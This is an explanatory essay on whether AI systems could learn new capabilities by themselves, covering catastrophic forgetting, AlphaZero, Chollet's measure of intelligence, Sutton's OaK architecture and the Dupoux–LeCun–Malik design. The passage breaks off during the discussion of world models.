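# Whether AI systems could acquire new capabilities by themselves, and why agency may be hard to build

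## What it means for an AI system to acquire a capability by itself

An AI system learns autonomously when it chooses what to learn, gathers the data, judges its own progress and updates itself. Few of today's AI systems work this way. When a company builds a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, its staff pick the material, write the goals, run the tests and decide when the result is good enough to release. The program normally does not change after release. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes learning in such systems as "outsourced" to human experts.

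Some researchers think a system that cannot learn new skills by itself lacks something central to intelligence. Others expect larger training runs, longer inputs, written memory and engineering done by AI systems to overcome this limitation. The two groups sometimes mean different things by "learn", "agent" and "autonomous".

### Capability and agency

A capability is something a system can do reliably across a range of cases, so a single success or failure does not settle whether the system has it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing weak spots in language models, treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failed item may only mean that the question was ambiguous or that the marking software misread the answer. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a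 Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a philosophical definition, which is roughly that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The scare quotes are theirs, and the main difficulty is defining precisely what trying means for a machine.

How reliably a skill must be performed before it counts as acquired is partly a matter of convention, for people as well as machines. Most studies of infants count a child as walking independently after five unsupported steps in a row, according to *Can slow and (un)steady still win the race?* (2026), a review of how children's gait develops. Other studies require anywhere from three to ten steps, or a distance of five metres. Two research teams could therefore disagree about when the same child first walked. Claims that a model has acquired a skill also depend on a threshold, which is often unstated.

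It also matters whether the capability is new. A model that fails at a task can succeed when the request is worded better, without learning anything, because it already had the ability. To show that a system has acquired a capability, one needs evidence that it lacked the capability before and that it now succeeds on cases it did not practise.

Agency here means the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods and adapt them as circumstances change. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) break agency into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding between them, planning and keeping track of the plan, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all of this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, and they prefer not to draw a single line between agents and non-agents.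 A sponge larva has barely the beginnings of a nervous system, yet it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and turns itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton are willing to call both of them agents, though very modest ones.

Software engineers use "agent" more loosely, for any AI system that takes actions in a loop, using tools and reacting to the results. Such a system may book flights or repair code for hours and still have little agency in the fuller sense. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals, while the system works out the sub-goals and the plan.

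### Acting, learning and choosing goals

The word "autonomous" can mean acting without supervision, learning without supervision or choosing one's own goals, and it is possible to do one of these without doing all three. A coding agent that works through the night acts without supervision, but its network does not change as it works. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, learned chess without seeing any human games, but it did not choose to play chess and could not have taken up anything else. A toddler who decides to go after the biscuit tin chooses its own goal and learns on its own how to reach it, but does both while an adult watches.

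The terms "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" can be misleading, because in machine learning they mean only that nobody labels the training examples by hand. A language model that learns to predict the next word, for example, gets the right answer from the text itself. People still choose the text, the network and the training schedule.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. The weights store whatever the network learns from training.

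The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the steps in developing a model. Developers and data workers first collect a huge amount of text and other material from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. In pretraining, the first and largest training phase, the model learns to predict this material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but does not yet work well as an assistant.

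Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images or good answers to typical questions, to improve it in a particular area.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training process adjusts the model's weights so that answers similar to the high-scoring ones become more likely. People can supply the scores by saying which answers they prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply them instead, such as a software test that the model's code must pass. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

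Developers then surround the model with a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and web access, and release the whole as a product. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, so a user who praises a chatbot's answer changes nothing in the network. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers in Transformer, makes this point and adds that fixed weights have a benefit, since malicious users could easily train the model to be racist if every conversation altered its weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has raised a related worry, that safety tests from before release might not remain valid for a model that kept changing.

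Developers make the later updates to a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they often fine-tune the existing version again or connect it to databases of recent facts, which avoids repeating all of pretraining. The Transformer article overstates the retraining involved when it describes developers retraining a model on everything it already learned plus the new material.

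### Where new learning can be kept

A released system can use new information even if its weights are fixed, because the weights are only one of the places that can store it. The weights are the hardest of these places to change. Information stored there shapes every answer without being looked up, and it lasts until the next round of training.

The context is the text in front of the model at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has pasted in. Models can adapt to this text with no change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model given the rules of an invented card game may play by them for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation starts without them. Transformer dates the first demonstration of in-context learning to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and notes that several models can now take in one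 to two million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once; two million tokens is about 25 novels.

External notes and tools are the remaining store. A harness can save facts about a user in a database, let an agent keep a file of lessons from earlier work, or fetch web pages and put the relevant passages into the context (called "retrieval"). An agent might also write a small program for a recurring job and run it again next month. All of this remains after a conversation ends, but the model has to find the right note, read it and apply it each time. Transformer compares the model to the amnesiac in the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body. Notes suit facts and procedures, but it is less clear that they can hold the kind of skill that people acquire by practice and struggle to put into words.

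### Catastrophic forgetting

A system could keep training its weights on whatever it encounters after release. The long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new material. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", and *CapTrack* (2026), a set of tests for forgetting in language models, still cites their paper.

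Even a very small network can show the effect. Suppose a network has two inputs and two weights, and its output is each input times its weight, added together. Both weights start at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right output is 1. Training raises the two weights equally until both are 0.5 and the network gets task A right. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right output is 2. The second weight has no effect on this output, so training doesn't change it and raises the first weight from 0.5 to 2, which gets task B right. But when the network is given task A again, it now outputs 2.5 instead of 1.

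The network had room for both tasks, since weights of 2 and −1 solve A and B together. Training on B alone misses that solution because of the rule for changing the weights:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L_B(θ(old))

Here θ stands for the weights, L_B for the error on task B, ∇L_B for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the step size. The rule does not include the error on task A. If training also includes examples of A, the same procedure does arrive at 2 and −1. Researchers call this replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that it greatly reduced forgetting in real language models, and that text the model had generated itself worked as well as the original pretraining data.

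Findings on how much large models forget when they are trained on something new vary a good deal. A table of earlier results in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes one paper with losses of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another with losses of about 10% that grew worse as models got larger. The training method also matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained under many settings, plotting what each gained on a new task against what it lost on unrelated tests. It found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same in a model with three billion weights, but reinforcement learning was slower to pick up the new task. That study covered only one small model and one subject, scientific question-answering.

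"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says without qualification that the new training destroys the old knowledge and that only retraining can restore it. This is true of the two-weight network but seems too strong as a general claim. The table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* lists 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues in which fine-tuning mainly skewed how the model inferred which task it faced and left the old capability in place. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) is about recovering damaged capabilities without retraining.

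### Who does the work of learning

Learning involves several jobs, and one can ask of each job who does it.

| Job | Language model | AlphaZero | Toddler learning to walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Developers; users set the tasks after release | Researchers, who chose the game | The toddler, with encouragement from adults |
| Gathering data | Developers and data workers; in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts | The program, by playing against itself | The toddler, by moving about and watching others |
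| Filtering it | Developers, data workers and their software | The program, whose search favours promising moves | The toddler, by what it attends to |
| Setting the reward | Developers, human raters and automatic checks | Researchers, who supplied the rules and the scoring | Inherited drives and sensations; adults add praise |
| Updating | Training software that developers start and stop | Training software, continually during the run | The toddler's brain, all the time |
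| Testing | Developers and outside evaluators | Researchers, in matches against other programs | The toddler, with every step or fall |
| Deciding when to stop | Developers | Researchers | Nobody; the toddler moves on to running and climbing |

AlphaZero's column is the mixed one. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules and a network with random weights. It then played itself, choosing each move by a search through possible continuations. At the end of a game the rules gave a score z of −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and training adjusted the weights to reduce

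(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as v, the network's forecast of the result, gets closer to the real result. The second shrinks as p, the network's move preferences, gets closer to π, the preferences produced by the search. The last keeps the weights from growing too large. The loop uses no human judgement once it is running. After four hours, the program played chess better than Stockfish, a champion chess engine.

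People did the rest. They chose chess, shogi and Go, provided 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, ran training for 700,000 steps and arranged the test matches. They also trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so no single copy had to learn shogi while retaining its ability to play chess. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, did one step by itself that AlphaZero dropped. It tested each new version against the best so far and replaced the best version only if the new one won by a margin of 55%.

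Chai and Railton draw from this history the encouraging lesson that the programs got better as their developers removed human input. That is fair for board games such as chess, which have exact rules and a final score that any computer can work out, but few of the things people would like AI systems to learn have either.

A toddler does more of the jobs than either program. Most children take their first unsupported steps at around 10 to 14 months, and while they are becoming skilled walkers they take roughly 9,000 steps a day, a figure quoted in *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*. Nobody assigns the steps or sorts the good ones from the bad. According to *Variety Wins*, which compares infants with soccer-playing robots, no step is ever repeated in quite the same way. Infants also select what they look at, and Dupoux and colleagues cite evidence that they prefer sequences of middling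 complexity, from which they presumably learn the most. But toddlers don't design their own rewards. Evolution made falls painful and new objects attractive, and parents cleared the floor. Autonomy in learning therefore comes in degrees, and the same learner can have more of it in some jobs than in others.

### What remains in dispute

Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning (adding knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones), told the publication Transformer what an AI system would have to do to learn at the human level. It would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, figure out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting its old memories.

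One question is whether context can replace changes to the weights. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. If long contexts and good notes can hold skills as well as facts, then fixed weights are an engineering detail and forgetting hardly matters. Otherwise, every released model has a limit on its capabilities that only its developers can raise.

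Acquiring a capability by itself can also mean that a system sets its own tasks and judges its own results. AlphaZero could practise alone because the rules of the game determined whether it had won. A system that invents its own exercises in law or biology needs some other way to tell good work from bad, and if it relies on its own judgement, it may reinforce its mistakes.

Another question is how well current agents cope with unfamiliar situations. An agent may do well on a task because its training covered many similar tasks. Such success is weak evidence of how it would do with a tool, game or workplace that its developers never anticipated. This is the easiest of the three questions to test, because researchers can put an agent in a new setting, withhold the instructions, and measure how long it takes to become competent and whether the competence lasts.

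## The view that learning new skills is the core of intelligence

The idea that a machine should learn its abilities rather than have them programmed in is about as old as AI research. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested that programmers imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educate the program until it reached adult ability. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the small amount of mechanism would be easy to program. He guessed that teaching the program would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected programmers to build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, a process he compared to evolution.

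Turing's machine learns, but it is not fully autonomous, because a teacher picks the lessons and the experimenter decides which machine to keep.

Many early AI researchers held a different view. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. By that definition, a program that plays chess well counts as AI, however it acquired the skill. Another founder, John McCarthy, wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, contrasts these two traditions, emphasizes the ability to learn, and gives that view an exact mathematical form.

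### Buying skill with knowledge and data

Chollet starts with chess. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play it, including planning, complex memory and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a machine would need those general abilities too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without them, by relying on search and on knowledge its programmers had put in. Neither the machine nor what its builders had learned was useful beyond similar board games.

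Skill at chess is still good evidence of intelligence in a person, because anyone who plays well must have learned to, and whatever let them learn chess would have let them learn many other things. A machine may have acquired its skill in another way. Chollet describes two such ways, and says that developers can use either to give a machine as much skill as they like.

Programmers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. Chollet's example of the second method is a table that stores past situations with a good response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. This is a kind of learning, and it is enough to master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples. As the table fills up, the program's score rises, but its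 ability to handle situations unlike its examples does not improve, because that depends only on how the program measures similarity.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example of this pattern. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

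In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the day worked much like such a table. He made this judgement before GPT-3 and in-context learning, and he allowed that later networks might generalise better. But he argued that a high score could not show that they did. Researchers would have to measure how much knowledge and data a network had used to reach that score.

AI researchers sometimes complain that whenever a machine masters something, critics say it wasn't real intelligence after all. Chollet answers that the intelligence in a chess program belongs to the people who worked out how to write it. He compares the finished program to the ink and paper on which somebody has written a proof.

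### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns skills over a range of tasks, accounting for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from what it practiced.

To make this exact, he separates the learner from what it produces. The learner trains on a task by responding to situations and getting feedback. It then outputs a "skill program", and the test measures how well this program handles new situations. For a neural network, the learner is the training procedure and the skill program is the trained network.

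The rest of the definition uses a measure of information. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as input, so it is small when b contains most of a. Since a program is also a string of bits, these quantities can measure how much information one program contains about another.

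Let S be the shortest program that passes the test, and let R be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

Priors are the share of S that the system already has before training starts:

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at start)] / H(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A chess program that also contains an encyclopedia pays almost nothing for the encyclopedia.

Experience is the relevant and new information that training offers, added up over the steps t:

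E = (1 / H(S)) × Σ [H(S | system at t) − H(S | system at t, data at t)]

Each term measures how much a perfect learner could have gained from that step, given what the system knew by then. Repeating a lesson adds to the total only if the system has not yet absorbed it, so a slow learner ends up with a large total.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the practice:

GD = H(S | R, system at start) / H(S)

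Chollet describes this as the fraction of the solution "explained" by the training solution and the initial system, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained, and his discussion fits the formula. If the simplest program that handled the practice also passes the test, GD is 0. In his small example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled False and 0.15 labeled True. One of the shortest rules that fit is "True if the number is above 0", but it gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is True. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer.

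The full formula averages over all the tasks T in the chosen range:

I = Avg over T of [ω × θ × Σ prob(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much one values that task. The sum runs over the possible courses of training, C, that bring the system up to the required level, each weighted by its probability. A system that reaches that level only half the time therefore loses about half its credit.

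Suppose that two systems reach the same score on a new task, system A after ten attempts and system B after ten million. The formula counts information, not attempts, so this doesn't mean that A is a million times more efficient. Let the shortest solution be 1,000 bits long, and let both systems start with 200 bits of it, so that P is 0.2. Each of A's ten attempts gives it 50 usable bits, which makes 500 bits and an E of 0.5. Most of B's attempts repeat things it has already absorbed and add nothing to its E. If one attempt in a thousand gives B 50 new bits, that makes 10,000 attempts, 500,000 bits and an E of 500. A third system, C, starts with the whole solution built in. All of these numbers are invented, and ω, θ and the probabilities are 1 throughout.

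| System | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalization difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ten attempts | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| B, ten million attempts | 0.2 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.0008 |
| C, solution built in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scores about 700 times higher than B, and C scores nothing, though all three do the task equally well.

The formula is hard to use on real systems. No program can compute H exactly, and Chollet concedes that it would generally be impractical to measure everything a system already knows. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. For this purpose he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer a rule from about three worked examples. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small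 numbers and simple geometry. Neither the system nor its developers should have seen the test puzzles.

The formula also omits computing power. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases it as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required, but "speed" is imprecise because the formula doesn't measure time. A system that learns from three examples by trying a billion candidate rules scores the same as one that sees the rule at once. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. Without them, a developer with enough computers has a third way to produce skill.

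The definition does not require autonomy either. Chollet counts both a teacher's lessons and exercises the learner finds for itself as training, and he does not try to model why the system pursues the goal. His basic version also wipes the system's memory between tasks, although he says one could extend it to learning over a lifetime. A system could score well on this measure even if people chose everything it learned, as they would for Turing's child machine.

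It is also unclear how the formula applies to a language model that learns in context. If the learner is the training procedure, the released model is only its product. But the released model can also turn experience into skill, for example by picking up an unfamiliar card game from a page of rules. One could instead treat the model as the learner and count everything it gained from pretraining as priors. Its score would then depend on how much of the game was new to it, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

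### Learning from experience

Chollet's formula treats relevant information the same whether it comes from a textbook or from the learner's own mistakes. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, think the source matters a great deal. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems now depend too heavily on what people have already written.

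Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits how capable AI systems can become. According to The Decoder's summary, they expect developers to run out of good text eventually. Text also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They accept that imitating people can make a system competent in many fields, but in a passage quoted by the newsletter onepercentrule, they doubt that it can make a system more capable than people. They also say that progress from human data alone is already slowing.

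"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes training AI systems on data that improves as the learner does, unlike a fixed collection of texts. AlphaZero's practice games became harder as the program improved because it played against itself. An agent that acts in the world and observes the results could have the same advantage in other fields. VentureBeat quotes the paper's prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

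Silver and Sutton expect such agents to learn from long streams of experience. A chatbot usually starts each conversation from nothing. An agent with a continuous stream could try something in March, see in June that it had failed, and adjust. It would also act on its surroundings, not only by talking with people, and would plan using what it had learned about the consequences of its actions.

They also call for "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of an action. When a human rater scores a proposed treatment plan highly, the reward reflects what the rater expects to happen, whereas a grounded reward would depend on whether the patient got better. In *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a post on a personal blog, Deniz gives the examples of a health agent that could check whether a user's sleep improved and a scientific agent that could measure whether a material became stronger. Such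 rewards can favour a method that every rater would have marked down. But people still have to choose the goals, such as better sleep.

Silver and Sutton date the start of the new era to 2024 and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, it learned through constant interaction with a formal proving system, software that checks whether a proof is valid. This is good evidence that learning from experience can achieve a lot in mathematics, but weaker evidence about medicine or management, because a proof checker gives quick and certain feedback, as the rules of chess do.

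The ceiling on imitation is hard to test. Developers now also train leading models by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so further progress by those models doesn't show whether human data alone would have been enough. The ceiling could also be above any one person's ability, because a model that has learned from chemists, lawyers and programmers can combine knowledge that none of them has alone.

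### Sutton's OaK architecture

Sutton has since gone further than the joint essay. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered a lecture he gave at MIT on 13 May 2026 and reported his view that large-scale pretraining is a "dead end" for superintelligence. He wants agents that learn continually while they are in use. According to NUS News, he predicted at the National University of Singapore that people would one day see large language models as a "momentary fixation of the world".

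In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel tried to put Sutton's case in its strongest form. He argued that language models cannot learn on the job, however large they become, so developers will need a new architecture that can. On this account, a separate training phase will then be unnecessary, because the agent will learn as it goes, as animals do. The conclusion depends heavily on the claim that language models cannot learn on the job, which holds if such learning requires changes to the weights but fails if a model can do the same with its context and notes.

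Sutton's own proposal is OaK, which stands for Options and Knowledge. In reinforcement learning, an option is a way of behaving that the agent can start and follow until some condition holds, such as walking until it reaches the door. The abstract of his MIT lecture, posted on the website of the university's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists three distinctive features of OaK.

All parts of the agent learn all the time, so there is no point after which it is finished.

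In the usual training rule, one number, the step size η, sets how far every weight moves in response to an error. In OaK, the agent learns a separate η for each weight by testing its predictions against new data as it arrives. Weights that already work well could then move slowly, which might protect old skills, while others stay free to change. The Decoder reports that Sutton regards catastrophic forgetting as a main fault of current systems.

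The agent also builds its own concepts and skills, in a cycle of five steps. Take a household robot that has no notion of cupboards:

1. It creates a new feature, a signal that happens to be on when a cupboard door is open.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of turning that signal on.
3. It learns by trial and error how to open the door.
4. It learns a model of what follows when it does this, for example that cups come into view.
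5. It plans with that model, and can now treat "open the cupboard" as a single move on the way to fetching a cup.

The cycle can then repeat, with new features that draw on the old ones. OaK's agent therefore sets its own subproblems, which Chollet's definition does not require of a learner. It is hard to specify how the agent should tell useful features from useless ones, since almost any pattern in its sensor data could become a subproblem.

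OaK is so far an outline of a design. Sutton presented it in a keynote at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, and galtay, a blogger who summarised the talk, enjoyed it but thought the ideas were not yet fully worked out. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a page for the talk from the Alberta institute Amii, includes Sutton's complaint that AI has largely "lost its way" as it has become an industry. A working OaK agent that outperformed systems trained in the usual way would be the most convincing support for that complaint.

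Sutton and Chollet both think learning is important, but they disagree about where it should start. Sutton's OaK agent begins with no knowledge of any particular domain. Chollet thinks it is a mistake to treat either people or machines as blank slates, and that developers should build in basic knowledge of objects, agents, number and space. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A system must therefore assume something about the world to learn anything quickly.

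### A changing world

Another argument for learning is practical and does not depend on what the word "intelligence" means. A fixed set of training data cannot cover everything a system will meet, because rare situations are too numerous and new ones keep appearing.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery robot meets ten kinds of odd situation once each per 1,000 trips, another 100 kinds once each per 10,000, another 1,000 kinds once each per 100,000, and so on. Each level accounts for 1% of all trips. To collect examples from the next level down, the developers must record about ten times as many trips, which reduces the share of unfamiliar trips by only one percentage point. Statisticians call such a distribution, in which individually rare events are common in total, heavy-tailed.

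Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive a car from labelled examples alone, which does not rule out other methods. He distinguishes known unknowns, which standard machine learning deals with, from unknown unknowns, which the developers did not foresee. A new photograph of a cat is a known unknown for a program that has seen thousands of cats. A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee has to deal with unknown unknowns.

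The problem is worse because streets change. Even if the developers recorded every situation on today's streets, some of those streets would be different next year. Chollet notes that evolution faces the same limit. Genes can encode only what stays true over very long periods, such as the solidity of objects, so animals have to learn the rest during their lives. On schooling, he similarly argues that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour that had earned the most sweets so far would be badly prepared for later life.

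The argument shows that a system cannot rely on having seen everything, but not that it must change its weights. A model may work out the right response by combining things it already knows, or it may read a description of the new street layout in its context. Researchers have to measure how much of the tail these substitutes can handle.

### Disputes over the definition

One can object that Chollet chose a definition that suits his conclusion. Psychologists have never agreed on one, and when two dozen prominent members of the field defined intelligence in the 1980s, their answers all differed somewhat. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that such a broad notion can be reduced to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

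Chollet largely accepts this point. He says that many definitions may be valid, and that he wants one that researchers can measure and aim at. This is reasonable, but it limits how the definition can be used. If someone calls language models unintelligent because they learn inefficiently, we learn only that they learn inefficiently, not whether they can do a given job.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a rival definition based on performance. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

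Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent π can expect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Deep Blue scores very low because it succeeds only at chess. A crude program that tallies which actions have earned rewards gets a higher score because it can pick up simple patterns in many environments.

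This measure resembles Chollet's because it also favors agents that learn quickly. An agent isn't told which environment it is in, so the faster it learns, the more reward it collects. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They answer that dealing with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only take patience. They conclude that intelligence seems to lie in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

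The two sides disagree about how to treat built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter don't penalize it. They say outright that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, because they care about how well a system works. Such a table would score close to zero on Chollet's measure if it already held the answers.

They also disagree about whether a single scale can cover all minds. Legg and Hutter want one that favours no species. Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialised. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore measures intelligence over tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents on their scale can shift with the choice of computer used to define K,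 and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as the basis for the weights.

A different objection is that a model which already knows almost everything may rarely need to learn. If it can draft the contract and find the bug today, its user has little reason to care how much data it was trained on. Chollet also concedes that performance on a task is the right measure when the task, as specified, is all that one wants. The argument that a changing world requires new learning still applies, but it is stronger for some jobs than for others. A model that translates standard contracts may go for years without encountering anything new, while one that runs a laboratory might encounter something new every week.

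People do not learn entirely by themselves either. Evolution gives them reflexes, expectations about objects, and ways of learning, and culture supplies most of the rest. Deniz objects that Silver and Sutton's reward-based account leaves out one of the main ways people learn, which is from each other through language. A child can learn arithmetic from others instead of rediscovering it, and a language model's training text could be seen as the same kind of inheritance.

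Chollet's measure of intelligence deals with part of this. He treats inherited knowledge as a prior and adjusts for it, but he does not adjust for inherited ways of learning, because he thinks intelligence consists of them. What people learn from books and teachers would count as experience. A fair comparison between a language model and a 30-year-old would then have to include the person's three decades of schooling, conversation and practice, and nobody knows how to measure that in bits.

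## A proposed design for a machine that learns by itself

In March 2026 the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux published a design for a machine that would learn without engineers to manage it. He wrote the paper with Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, and Jitendra Malik, who works on computer vision. It came out of several years of discussion and a 2025 workshop at Meta with researchers who study infants. The design is an outline with no working system, like Sutton's OaK, but this machine, unlike the OaK agent, would start with a good deal of inherited structure.

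### What engineers do now

A toddler with a new toy may bang it, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what else it could do. She switches between these ways of learning without being told to. A language model also learns in more than one way, but engineers set the order in advance.

Dupoux and colleagues think current systems lack three abilities that are common among animals: selecting their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing.

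The paper describes three obstacles to building a machine that learns by itself. Researchers have split the study of learning into subfields that rarely interact, engineers do the coordinating that a learner should do for itself, and nobody has a good method for building a combined system at scale. The design addresses the first with two learning systems, called A and B, the second with a controller called System M, and the third with a simulated evolution that sets up all three systems.

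Imitation is the paper's main example of why a learner needs every part. Suppose a child watches her father unscrew the lid of a jar and then tries to do it herself.

### System A: learning from observation

System A covers learning in which the learner builds a model of what it sees and hears. Infants learn this way about faces, without anyone rewarding them. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their sensitivity to monkey faces. The child also uses System A when she comes to expect that a lid will lift off after a few turns.

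The training objective is

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x_in), x_tar) ]

Each example x comes from a dataset, D. The task generator, G, splits it into an input, x_in, and a target, x_tar. The network f, with weights θ, predicts the target from the input. L measures its error, E averages that error over the data, and "arg min" means the weights that make this average smallest. For a language model, x_in might be "the cat sat on the" and x_tar "mat". For video, they might be two seconds of film and the moment that follows.

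This objective works well with huge amounts of data, and what a network learns from it often transfers to other tasks. But people have to choose D and design G, and the formula gives the system no way to get different data. A passive observer also has trouble separating cause from coincidence. If the father always hums while he opens jars, humming predicts an open jar about as well as turning the lid does.

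### System B: learning from action

Infants do not learn to walk by copying adults. They roll, crawl and wobble, and try things until something works. System B covers this learning by trial and error, and its objective is the standard one in reinforcement learning:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t) ], summed over t from 0 to T

Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the action, and r is the reward. The policy, π, is the rule for picking an action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.35 when it comes after ten steps and as 0.005 after fifty.

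System B can search, so it may find solutions that nobody has demonstrated. But it usually needs a very large number of attempts, and somebody has to specify the reward. Dupoux and colleagues put the number of independent movements in robotics and animation at roughly 200 to 300. Even if each of 200 joints could only bend, straighten or stay still, there would be 3^200 (about 10^95) combinations at every moment, and a child who tried them at random would never open the jar.

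A and B differ in where the learner's data come from. The paper treats this distinction as separate from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 (fast thinking) and System 2 (slow thinking). Both A and B can involve either kind of thinking.

### World models

System A can narrow System B's search by describing the world more compactly. Dupoux and colleagues cite a program called CURL, which learned a compact description of the screen in Atari games. An agent using this description did as well as one whose programmers had coded the game's state by hand. System A can also group many small movements into one skill, such as gripping the lid.

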